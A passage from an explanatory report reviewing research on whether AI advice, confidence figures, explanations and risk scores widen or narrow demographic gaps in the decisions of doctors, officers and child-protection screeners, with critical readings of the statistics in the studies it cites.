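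According to both versions of the abstract, the AI reduced the difference in accuracy between light and dark skin. The figures come from statistical models that adjust for participants' characteristics.

| | Gap without AI | Gap with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 3.3 points (p = .007) | 1.7 points (p = .166) |
| Primary care doctors | 4.6 points (p = .069) | 2.9 points (p = .248) |

The lay people's gap was statistically significant before the AI's help but not afterwards, which does not show that the gap changed. The 95% confidence interval was 0.9 to 5.7 points without AI and −0.7 to 4.1 points with it, so a constant gap of about 2.5 points would be well within both intervals. The doctors' gap wasn't significant even before the AI's help.

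Direct tests of the change in the gap give p-values of .356 for lay people and .641 for doctors, so neither experiment shows that the gap shrank. The supplementary tables for lay people are also inconsistent, because the coefficient for the change indicates that the gap grew by 0.6 points, while the before-and-after figures imply that it shrank by 1.6 points.

For doctors, the estimated change is a reduction of 1.7 points, with a confidence interval from a reduction of 8.7 points to an increase of 5.3. This interval includes the five-point increase that Groh and colleagues found, so the later experiment was too imprecise to rule out their result.

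### What could explain a difference between the experiments

If the results do differ, several features of the experiments could be responsible.

| | Groh and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care doctors analysed | 350 | 153 |
| AI's accuracy | 47% or 84% | About 79% |
| What doctors saw | Name of a disease | A prediction with its confidence, or one of three kinds of explanation |
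| Main diseases | Eight | Four |
| Leading diagnosis right without AI | 13% | 11.5% |
| Change in the gap between skin tones | 5 points wider with the 47% system | 1.7 points narrower, could be chance |

Xu and colleagues favour the AI's accuracy as the explanation. They suggest that doctors may adopt more wrong predictions from a weaker system, especially for harder cases such as images of dark skin. They also write that the 84% system in the earlier experiment reduced the gap much as theirs did. In the main text of the earlier article, Groh and colleagues report the wider gap for the 47% system but give no corresponding figure for the 84% system. That figure would be better evidence than any comparison between the two experiments, because they assigned the two systems to doctors at random.

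The accuracy explanation is plausible but incomplete because, according to the formula, a more accurate AI narrows the gap only if officers' decisions about the two groups differ more when the AI is wrong than when it is right. Among the primary care doctors in Groh's study, the gap in the whole list widened because correct suggestions helped less with dark skin. If doctors reject more correct suggestions for dark skin than for light skin, giving them more correct suggestions could widen the gap.

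The 79% accuracy in Xu's experiment also depended on which images the researchers chose. On the full test set, their system's balanced accuracy (which weights each disease equally) for the four main diseases was only 48%, with 49% for light skin and 43% for dark. Doctors using this system in a clinic would therefore probably receive advice closer in quality to that of Groh's weaker system, and less even between skin tones, than the advice in the experiment.

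Groh's experiment can't show whether opacity widened the gap, because it had no clearer display for comparison. Every doctor saw only a disease name and knew neither the system's accuracy nor its confidence. Xu and colleagues did vary the display, but they report the gap only for all four displays together. Separate results would have been imprecise anyway, because each display had about a quarter of the doctors. That would roughly double the margin of error on the change in the gap, from seven points either way to 14.

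## Can a reason or a confidence figure be less reliable for one group?

Advice that is equally accurate for two groups can still widen the gap between them. Many systems are more accurate for one group than for another, and a confidence figure can hide this. In an invented example, a system marks 1,000 recommendations as 80% likely to be right.

| | Marked 80% | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
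| Group A | 900 | 738 | 82% |
| Group B | 100 | 62 | 62% |
| Both groups | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The 80% figure is correct across all 1,000 cases. Suppose an officer working alone would be right in 70% of cases from either group. An officer who trusts the figure would reasonably follow every recommendation. This raises accuracy for group A from 70% to 82% but lowers it for group B from 70% to 62%. The officer accepts 38 wrong recommendations about group B, when 80% accuracy would mean 20, and nothing on the screen shows the difference.

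An officer is unlikely to notice the problem from experience. Out of 50 recommendations marked 80%, about five would concern group B. Even if the AI were right 80% of the time for that group, three or fewer of those five would be correct about a quarter of the time, so a score that low is only weak evidence that the 80% figure is wrong for group B.

A model's confidence can also fail to track its accuracy when a file just mentions someone's group. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, gave nine language models 2,364 questions from the American medical licensing exam, with and without a sentence about the patient's sexual orientation or religion. They measured confidence by how consistently a model answered the same question when asked ten times. When the sentence described the patient as homosexual, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by 3.1 percentage points and its confidence by only 0.1.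 Describing the patient as heterosexual lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, so part of the drop may come from adding any such sentence.

Testoni and Calixto call the overall pattern a "calibration crisis", which is too strong for GPT-5.1, the most accurate model they tested. Its accuracy fell by 1.4 points and its confidence by 1.3, so a reader would have had some warning. But it still made a serious error on one open-ended question, where it switched from the right answer, kidney failure caused by liver disease, to an HIV-related kidney disease that nothing in the case supported, and its confidence stayed high.

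### Calibration for every group

The obvious remedy is to require the figure to be right for each group separately. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, define this for predicted probabilities. Take all the members of a group to whom the system gives the value *v*. The system is calibrated for that group if, at every *v*,

|*v* − average true probability among those members| ≤ *α*

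where *α* is a small permitted error. The definition also works for confidence figures if the predicted event is that the recommendation is right. In the example, the error for group B is |0.80 − 0.62| = 0.18.

A lender could satisfy this definition and still treat people badly by giving everyone in a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The scores would be calibrated for the community, but members who could easily repay would score no higher than their neighbours. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore propose multicalibration, which requires calibration for every group in a large collection of groups that may overlap, such as all those defined by combinations of four recorded facts.

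Their algorithm starts with a set of predictions and looks for a group and a score level at which the predictions are too high or too low on average. It corrects those predictions and repeats the search until no large error remains. In the example, it would change the confidence figure to 82% for group A and 62% for group B. The officer would then keep their own answers for group B and be right 70% of the time, which would shrink the gap between the groups from 20 points to 12. The 12-point gap would remain because the correction makes the confidence figure more accurate but doesn't improve the advice.

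Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration hardly reduces overall accuracy, but its benefit can also be hard to see in an overall measure. In the example, the correction lowers the average squared difference between the confidence figure and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) only from 0.160 to 0.156, because nine in ten cases belong to group A. A developer who looked only at overall performance would have little reason to make the correction.

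### Small groups and missing records

An agency can correct a confidence figure only for groups with enough cases. If 62 of 100 recommendations about group B were right, the margin of error would be about ten points, which is small enough to show that a confidence figure of 80% is too high. With 20 cases and the same share right, the margin would be about 21 points, and 80% could be correct. Combining characteristics soon produces groups this small, because ten yes-or-no facts define 59,049 groups if each can be yes, no or left open.

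Repeated records of the same people make the evidence look stronger than it is. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) describes a check of whether a deepfake detector's trust score was calibrated for different demographic groups. The test data held many video frames but only 70 people, so the researchers calculated uncertainty by person rather than by frame, and they reported a null result. An agency that makes several decisions about each claimant would likewise have to calculate uncertainty by claimant.

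Some summary measures also understate errors for small groups. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) notes that its main measure can be low for a small group even when the confidence figure is badly wrong, because it depends on group size. In the example, multiplying each group's error by its share of cases gives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points for group A and 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 points for group B. The two errors count equally, although group B's figure is nine times as far off.

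Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) say in *MCGrad* that companies have made little use of multicalibration, partly because most methods require someone to list the groups by hand. Their method, developed at Meta, needs no list, but it still needs data that distinguish the groups. If an agency records neither ethnicity nor anything closely related to it, no method can split the 80% into 82% and 62%. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (2024) notes that the usual approach assumes recorded features can approximate unrecorded groups, and proposes an alternative to listing the groups.

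Calibration also can't correct bias in the outcome data it treats as the truth. If police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, a score calibrated to arrests will overstate that group's offending. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that multicalibration does not address unfair data.

### Why calibrated scores produce unequal error rates

Suppose a system estimates every jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment as either 20% or 60% and flags those at 60%. Suppose also that both scores are exactly right in both groups.

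| | Group A (1,000 people) | Group B (1,000 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 60% and flagged | 500 | 100 |
| Scored 20% and not flagged | 500 | 900 |
| Become long-term unemployed | 400 | 240 |
| Flagged, among those who find work | 200 of 600 (33%) | 40 of 760 (5%) |
| Missed, among the long-term unemployed | 100 of 400 (25%) | 180 of 240 (75%) |

The error rates differ because the groups have different base rates (40% of one group and 24% of the other become long-term unemployed). Moving the cut-off for one group could equalise one of the error rates, but people with the same risk would then get different recommendations. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues cite proofs that when base rates differ, calibrated predictions cannot also have equal error rates, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

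Hébert-Johnson and colleagues usually prefer calibration, and give the example of a forecast made a year ahead. It gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city 20%, and it then rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. The first city's mayor could complain that its dry days were given a much higher chance of rain than the second city's, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry. They accept that equal error rates may be the better aim when past discrimination caused the difference between groups.

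Confidence figures should probably be calibrated within each group, because the officer needs to know how likely this recommendation is to be wrong. But a calibrated figure could replace over-reliance on advice about group B with under-reliance. Most recommendations correctly marked 62% are right, yet people solving logic puzzles in a study by Fregosi and colleagues usually failed to benefit from correct advice marked low-confidence.

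### Giving the uncertain cases to people

An agency could let the system decide the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to officers, an approach researchers call selective classification. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested it on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. In one, a model judged how two sentences were logically related. When it skipped the half of the cases where its confidence was lowest, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy and from 77% to 95% for the group with the next lowest, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

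In a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model skipped more low-confidence cases, because its most confident answers about that group were more often wrong. This can happen when a model has learned a shortcut. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube on an X-ray instead of the fluid. It can then report with high confidence that there is no fluid in patients who have it but have not yet been treated.

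The next example has 100 cases from each group. In each group, the system is confident about 60 cases, and officers decide the other 40 with 70% accuracy.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right if the AI decides all 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Right among the 60 confident cases | 58 | 36 |
| Right among the 40 that officers decide | 28 | 28 |
| Right decisions overall | 86 | 64 |

Both groups gain, but the gap grows from 20 points to 22. The AI makes 24 wrong decisions about group B that no officer sees, and two about group A. If officers were right about group B only 60% of the time, that group would gain nothing and the gap would grow to 26 points.

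Jones and colleagues deliberately chose datasets in which models were known to use shortcuts, and many of their groups were not demographic, so their results don't show how common the problem is. When they trained models to be about equally accurate across groups, skipping uncertain cases helped every group. That training requires a record of who belongs to which group.

Checking how many cases the system hands over from each group would not be enough, since it hands over 40 from each in the example. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports that models predicting students' answers withheld predictions in 19–22% of cases for every gender, 15–18% for younger students and 22–29% for older ones. These rates don't show how accurate the remaining predictions were for each group. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) makes the related criticism that researchers typically check such methods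 only for broad protected groups and don't examine gaps between smaller ones.

The example also assumes that officers decide these cases as well as they would without AI, but they may do worse. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 American clinicians to choose treatments for hospital patients with breathing failure. For some conditions, the clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you" instead of a prediction. In these cases, they failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% without AI. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had all confirmed that it did not mean this.

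The cases without AI always came first, so clinicians' tiredness could explain part of the increase. Jabbour and colleagues did not compare groups of patients. But if a system withheld its predictions more often for one group, that group could have more of these missed treatments.

In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) argue that withholding uncertain predictions could amount to indirect discrimination under British equality law if it sends some groups through a slower or less consistent process more often than others. They prefer showing the prediction with a warning. They ran no experiment. They acknowledge that the warning could backfire if a judge used it as a reason to reject an uncertain prediction that favoured the defendant.

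### Explanations that fit one group worse

Some explanation methods use a simple model to approximate a complex one. LIME, which produced the Swedish caseworkers' list of ten factors, is one of them. An explanation's fidelity is how closely the simple model's answers match the complex model's. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared fidelity between groups in data on income, law students, intensive care patients and reoffending.

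The largest gap came from a neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam, where LIME's fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21 percentage points below the average. For the intensive care and reoffending data, the shortfall was under one point, so the 21-point gap is far from typical. SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, because its shares always add up to the model's prediction, but gaps appeared when it used fewer. The worst-served group was not always a minority.

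Low fidelity for one group can also make a system look fairer than it is. Suppose a model recommends a training place for 50% of group A and 30% of group B, while the simple model used to explain it recommends one for 50% and 45%. Someone who judged the system by its explanations would see a gap of five points instead of 20. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the difference between the two gaps equals the difference between the groups in the simple model's average error, here 15 points.

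To estimate the effect on decisions, the researchers simulated an admissions officer, taking the officer's chances of deciding correctly from an experiment on a different task. Larger gaps between groups in the fidelity of explanations produced larger gaps in the accuracy of admissions decisions. No real officers took part, so the result depends on the assumption that they would respond to poor explanations as participants did in that experiment.

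Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, survey over 300 publications and identify three sources of unequal explanations: how the data represent each group, a mismatch between the explanation method and the model, and differences in how much groups can do with the reasons they receive. They propose that explanations should not depend on a person's protected group when the relevant facts are the same.

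The hard part is deciding which facts are relevant. A risk score that uses gender to avoid overstating women's risk seems to fail this test unless gender counts as relevant. Popoola and Sheppard also point out that no existing measure shows whether all groups can understand an explanation and act on it equally well.

### How language models justify the same decision

Written reasons don't come from a simple model whose fidelity researchers could measure, so Veldanda's *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the text itself. Five language models explained decisions in hiring, medical triage, credit and law. The prompts came in 400 pairs that were identical except for a demographic cue, usually a name. Each prompt stated the decision, so the models only had to justify it.

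Veldanda used eight measures:

- the number of words
- the number of distinct reasons
- how positive the tone was
- the amount of hedging, such as "might" or "unclear"
- the reading level
- the variety of vocabulary
- the share of specialist terms
- how much the text changed when the model had to justify the opposite decision

All eight differed significantly within pairs, and the average difference in length was 30 words. But Veldanda ignored the direction of each difference and tested whether its size was above zero, which it will be whenever two texts are not identical. If women's explanations were 30 words longer in half the pairs and 30 words shorter in the other half, this test would find a strong disparity even though neither gender was worse off on average. A fairer comparison would have included pairs with two names from the same group.

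The results that account for direction are much weaker. Of the 25 comparisons reported, four were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Explanations for women were 17 words longer than those for men and gave more reasons. Explanations for Muslims gave fewer reasons than those for Christians and were harder to read, but this comparison used only eight prompt templates. None of the differences by race was significant, although the paper opens with an invented example in which a Black woman gets a curt rejection and a white man gets a helpful one.

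Qwen3 32B had by far the largest differences in length, sometimes writing fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. This may be partly an artefact, because Veldanda capped the length of replies and deleted the model's reasoning, so a short explanation could be what remained after the reasoning had used up most of the limit. Names suggest social class as well as ethnicity or religion.

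No person rated the explanations, and longer ones are not necessarily better for the people they concern. In the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, the medical students did worse after wrong advice when it came with a reason. If officers react the same way, fuller justifications for women could make wrong decisions about women harder to catch.

### Evidence from people's decisions

The findings above on unequal confidence, confident errors and unequal explanations all come from tests of models in which nobody used the advice. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* tested a form of multicalibration on people playing a card game, but its groups were levels of the players' own confidence, not demographic groups.

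The closest test with people used lists of possible answers instead of confidence figures. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, gave each of 600 online participants one of three tasks: identifying people's occupations from photographs, identifying them from biographies, or recognising emotions in recorded speech. Some participants worked alone. Others saw a list of likely answers from the AI, which was longer when the AI was less certain. The standard lists were designed to contain the right answer 90% of the time overall, and the adjusted lists 90% of the time within each group.

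The table shows how much each kind of list changed the odds of a correct answer, compared with working alone.

| Task and groups | Standard lists | Lists equally reliable for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, younger / older people | +34% / +8% | +37% / −9% |
| Biographies, women / men | +46% / +63% | +91% / +44% |
| Speech, women / men | +34% / +36% | +43% / +12% |

Making the lists equally reliable across groups made their benefits less equal in all three tasks. Cresswell and colleagues explain that the AI needs longer lists to reach 90% reliability for a group for which it is less accurate, and longer lists help people less. They recommend making the lists about equally long for each group instead.

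The evidence for this pattern is weaker than its consistency suggests. Cresswell and colleagues compared the most-helped group with the least-helped one, and chance alone would produce some gap between them even if the lists helped every group equally. They also did not directly test whether the adjusted lists widened the gap. Because the experiment used lists rather than single percentages, it can't show how group-calibrated confidence figures would affect officers' decisions.

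## What happened to racial gaps when child protection workers were given risk scores?

Few of the experiments on AI advice and demographic groups involved officials doing their actual jobs. Child protection is the main exception, and its workers usually see a risk score with little or no explanation. In a randomised trial in Colorado, showing workers such a score may have narrowed the racial gap in investigations. Research in other counties suggests how that could happen, but the evidence on race is weaker than it first appears.

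### What screeners know and what the score adds

American child protection agencies respond to about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year (Grimon and Mills, 2026, *Better Together?*). A screener or small team usually has only minutes to decide whether to send an investigator. Wrongly dismissing a report may leave a child in danger, while wrongly pursuing one puts a family through an intrusive and sometimes traumatic investigation.

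In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, a model scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would remove the child from home within two years. Most of its predictive power came from the household's past contact with the agency. The model did not use race or the report that had just come in. Workers knew what kinds of information the model used, but not why a particular child's score was high or low.

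The screen also showed the chance of removal at each score, from under 0.5% at a score of 1 to 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. Teams appear to have discussed only the score. The score alone could mislead them, because a rise from 15 to 20 looks modest but more than triples the chance of removal.

Removal is also a decision by the agency, not a direct measure of abuse, so the score can reproduce any bias in past removals.

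### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills's trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. On weekday mornings, teams of about five social workers discussed new reports until they agreed on what to do. Households were randomly assigned to have the score available or not, and they kept that assignment if someone reported them again. Teams could ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

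The main outcomes came from statewide hospital records, so they did not depend on the agency's view of whether a child had come to harm. Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries than children whose teams did not, at about 0.13 visits per child compared with 0.17 (p = .068). They were also 0.05 standard deviations lower on an index of six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment (p = .046). For comparison, children whom the agency took into foster care during the trial were 0.46 standard deviations higher on this index than other children.

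The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell from about 1.5% to 0.6% (p = .004). Grimon and Mills had specified the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index or the analysis of extreme cases. When they counted each relevant visit once, the reduction was 13% (p = .100). A benefit to children is therefore likely but not certain.

Teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better which children to investigate, on grounds other than the scores. They investigated about 30% of children with or without the tool, and seeing the scores did not make them investigate high-scoring children more often. When scores were available, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower among children whom teams did not investigate, though this difference was only marginally significant. Among children they did investigate, the share found to have injuries rose from 6% to 11%.

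The teams' notes offer a possible explanation. Teams with the tool were 4.3 percentage points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" (p = .039), and 4.1 points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = .059). Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised a long family history, which freed workers to consider what had changed and who was looking after the children. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

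This account is plausible, but the changes in the notes were small. A model that used the topics in the notes to predict whether a team had the tool scored 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Grimon and Mills also acknowledge that seeing a score, whatever its value, might have reminded workers to think about family history.

### Investigations of Black children

Without the tool, teams investigated Black children far more often than other children with similar scores. The next table shows the gap in percentage points, derived from Grimon and Mills's regressions.

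| Children's scores | Gap without the tool | Gap with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Below the median | 43 | 2 |
| Above the median | 11 | 11 |
| All children | 20 | 7 |

The racial gap nearly disappeared among children with low risk scores and stayed the same among those with high scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. This result is the opposite of what selective adherence predicts, which is that workers would discount low scores for Black children.

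However, only 170 of the 4,681 children were Black. Some of the groups used for the table had as few as 23 children, and siblings shared a decision. The 13-point reduction across all scores could be chance, since its margin of error runs from a fall of 34 points to a rise of eight. The 41-point reduction among low-scoring children is statistically significant, but the result from the version of this analysis that the researchers registered in advance is not. When they added information on race from hospital records, the estimated reduction roughly halved and was no longer significant. The initial gap among low-scoring children is 60 points in the paper's text but 43 in its regression table.

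The trial provides even less information on whether Black children were safer. The estimated gap in harm between Black children and others shrank by 0.23 standard deviations, but the margin of error runs from a reduction of almost one standard deviation to an increase of half of one. The gaps for Hispanic children, girls and low-income children also appeared to shrink by more than half, but each of those changes could also be due to chance. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result for the four groups, which Grimon and Mills now attribute to a mistake in how they used their statistical software.

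They also calculated that if the agency had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, it would have investigated Hispanic and low-income children more often than workers did without the tool. So workers' freedom to depart from the score mattered for these groups, even though their decisions without the tool had been the problem for Black children.

### How caseworkers interpreted the scores

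*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports. Transcripts record more of a discussion than team notes do. A random subset of the reports went to teams that could use a similar tool. These teams first reviewed the family's history and the new report, discussed what to do, and only then looked at the score.

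Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but found middling ones useless. One caseworker called a score of 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. When a score agreed with the team's decision, caseworkers accepted it and moved on, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question one.

The tool gave no reasons for its scores, so caseworkers came up with their own. When a score disagreed with their own judgment, they usually explained it away by saying that it gave too much weight to old history or a parent's drinking, or that the tool could not know about a recent divorce or a family already receiving help. Some of these objections were sound, because the model did not use the current report. Others were guesses. For example, one caseworker thought a score was probably low because the only history was a drink-driving charge, but the model did not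 use parents' criminal records.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that a score changed. After seeing a score of 16, a team investigated possible physical abuse that it had been about to dismiss. After seeing a score of 20, another team asked colleagues to add a sexual abuse allegation to an open case. Both changes increased intervention. If scores usually change decisions in this direction, the extra investigations will fall mainly on groups with higher scores, even if officers respond to the same score in the same way for everyone.

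The statistics are weaker evidence than the transcripts that the scores had limited influence. Decisions were not significantly associated with scores (p = .72), but the margin of error is wide enough that the odds of an investigation could be three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. Caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new. Eiermann and colleagues did not compare discussions about Black and white children, so the study helps explain how workers use opaque scores but does not show what happens to racial gaps.

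Scores seemed to matter more in Grimon and Mills's trial, perhaps because of when teams saw them. Teams in that trial looked at the score after hearing the allegation but before deliberating, so it could shape the questions they asked. In Douglas County, the team saw the score after reaching a decision, which it might then want to defend.

### A county where only morning teams saw scores

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States whose computer system could display risk scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They found that the tool modestly reduced investigations of lower-risk reports without increasing investigations of higher-risk ones, and that the effect faded over time. In their fullest model, use of the tool was associated with investigation rates about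 nine percentage points lower for both low- and medium-risk reports, and about two points lower for reports at either extreme of risk.

This pattern is hard to reconcile with Douglas County, where caseworkers ignored middling scores. The difference may arise because the screen in the western county also gave each score a label, from "very low" to "very high", and a colour, from green to red. Caseworkers may find "low" easier to interpret than an 8. But when Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports just above and below each change of label, they mostly found no effect. Investigations rose where the label changed from high to very high, and unexpectedly fell where it changed from very low to low.

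Time of day was a weaker basis for comparison than random assignment. After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, and the two saw somewhat different kinds of report. The paper describes comparing how morning and afternoon decisions changed once the tool arrived, but also says that unreliable timestamps made such a comparison impossible. Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial, so she was not a disinterested evaluator of this kind of system.

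The main results are not reported separately for Black and white children. In their review of earlier research, Haim and Vaithianathan describe an analysis of 121 counties, which found that using risk models was associated with smaller racial gaps but possibly with more intervention in poor families. An agency that monitored only race could miss any such increase.

### Did overrides in Allegheny County correct the algorithm?

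Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk score since August 2016. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every report that scored 15 or more and no others. It excluded reports that the law or agency rules decided automatically.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
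|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 points |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

Workers with the tool therefore produced less than half the gap that the score alone would have produced, though the county never used the score alone to make decisions. The gap was only about two points smaller than before workers had the tool, and it narrowed because investigations of white children rose more than investigations of Black children. Other changes over those years could account for the narrowing.

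The comparison with the score also says less about workers' judgement than the paper's title suggests. Suppose workers investigate a share *x* of high-scoring children and a share *y* of the rest, whatever their race. The racial gap is then

*d* · (*x* − *y*)

where *d* is the difference between the groups in how many children score high, here 20 points. If workers follow every score, *x* is 1, *y* is 0 and the gap is 20 points. If they ignore the scores and toss a coin, *x* equals *y* and the gap vanishes. Overriding scores in both directions narrows the gap even when the overrides are arbitrary.

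The paper's figures imply the following rates of investigation.

| Score | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 20 | 69% | 65% |
| 1 to 14 | 45% | 40% |

Workers were slightly more likely to investigate Black children than white children on the same side of the cut-off. If they had investigated both groups at the average rate for each side, the gap would have been about five points instead of nine. Black children may have had higher scores within each side or more serious allegations, so this does not prove unequal treatment. But it shows that greater leniency towards high-scoring Black children was not the reason the gap narrowed.

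A technical fault adds to the uncertainty. Until December 2017, the tool showed workers wrong scores for some reports, but Cheng and colleagues used the corrected scores in their analysis. Some apparent overrides therefore went against corrected scores that the workers had not seen.

### What workers knew, and how they differed

Cheng and colleagues also observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) appears to report on the same visits, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Kawakami and colleagues found that workers relied less on the score when they knew something it left out, or when they thought it predicted the wrong thing. Workers wanted to know whether a child was in danger now, while the model predicted what might happen over two years.

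Cheng and colleagues describe two cases in which the caseworker's judgment depended on a fact that was in the current report but not in the model. One family scored 20, but the caseworker saw no use in an investigation because the child was already in custody. Another report had a very low score, but the caseworker wanted to investigate because it alleged that a mother was withholding her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine, and someone had made a similar allegation before.

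Workers also tried to correct for what they thought was bias in the score. Nine of the 13 believed that it overestimated risk for families with long public records and underestimated it for those without them, since people who can afford private therapists appear less often in county data. This could affect racial gaps, because Black families have more contact with public agencies on average. But workers did not know how the model weighed each fact. According to the county, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families, compared with similar families that did not receive them.

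The workers disagreed about whether to consider race. Two caseworkers and three supervisors said they did not look at it. Five caseworkers did take it into account, because they thought people were too quick to report Black families. One felt that a colour-blind assessment was "ignoring the point". Different workers could therefore interpret the same report differently, although a supervisor reviewed each caseworker's recommendation and colleagues often discussed difficult cases.

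These accounts may partly be after-the-fact explanations. The researchers showed workers the figures on racial gaps before asking them to explain the gaps. The interviews took place in 2021, three years after the period the figures cover. By then the county was using a newer version of the tool.

A score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" investigation unless a supervisor documented a reason to override it, which supervisors did for 21% of the children concerned. Kawakami and colleagues found that organisational pressure of this kind affected how much workers relied on the tool, so workers who knew a score was wrong did not always find it easy to act on that knowledge.

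### When independent information protects people

An opaque score does not necessarily widen a racial gap when workers have relevant information of their own and are free to use it. Child protection workers had an allegation that the model had never processed, whereas the primary care doctors whose accuracy gap widened had to judge the same photograph as the AI, and many had little experience of dark skin. Kawakami and colleagues also describe a study by De-Arteaga and others, which found encouraging evidence that Allegheny's workers could compensate for erroneous scores. Such evidence is a more direct test of over-reliance than a change in the racial gap.

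Independent information and discretion are not enough by themselves to narrow racial gaps. American judges have both when they make bail decisions, but research by Albright, cited by Cheng and colleagues, found that judges with a risk score produced a larger racial gap than either the score alone or judges before its introduction. Decision-makers' own information can also be biased, as caseworkers recognised when they distrusted reports about Black families. Child protection teams may have done better because several people discussed each case, but no experiment compared teams with individuals.

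An agency can also narrow the racial gap in investigations by missing Black children in danger, but that can widen the gap in accuracy. Cheng and colleagues report that the official evaluation of the Allegheny tool found a smaller racial gap in investigations but a possibly larger one in accuracy. In their own analysis, the score predicted its target outcomes better than workers did. Those outcomes are an imperfect standard, though, because an investigation can lead to a removal, and new reports depend on who chooses to call.

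None of these studies compared an unexplained score with an explained one, so they can't show that leaving out the reasons is harmless or that listing them would have helped. An explanation might have corrected the mistaken belief about criminal records in Douglas County, but it might also have made workers more willing to accept a wrong score.

The safeguard also depends on workers having information that the model lacks. Grimon and Mills think that keeping the current allegation out of the model may have helped, because workers knew exactly what they could add. Eiermann and colleagues ask what will happen when newer AI tools analyse the written allegation as well. Such a tool might predict harm more accurately, but workers would find its errors harder to catch because they would be relying on the same text.

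## Which changes to the display or the procedure have helped, and for whom?

Child protection workers could question an unexplained score because they knew things that the model did not. Officers without that advantage need other help, and researchers have tried changing what the screen shows and when it shows it. Any change that makes people reject more advice of every kind will reduce over-reliance, so a fair test also counts the right advice they reject. In terms of the accuracy formula, a remedy raises final accuracy only if

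(1 − *a*) · (rise in *r*) > *a* · (fall in *c*)

If an AI system is right 80% of the time and people start rejecting one more percentage point of its correct advice, they have to correct four more percentage points of its errors to keep their overall accuracy the same. If it is right 95% of the time, they have to correct 19 more percentage points.

### Making people think before they accept

Researchers call a step that interrupts a quick answer "cognitive forcing". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on 199 online participants. One group had to decide before seeing the advice, another had to click a button to see it, and a third had to wait 30 seconds for it. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave suggestions with reasons,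 and its suggestions were correct for 75% of the meals.

The next table covers the first half of the task, finding the main source of carbohydrate. The figures for correct advice are approximate because they are calculated from the other accuracy rates.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
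| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

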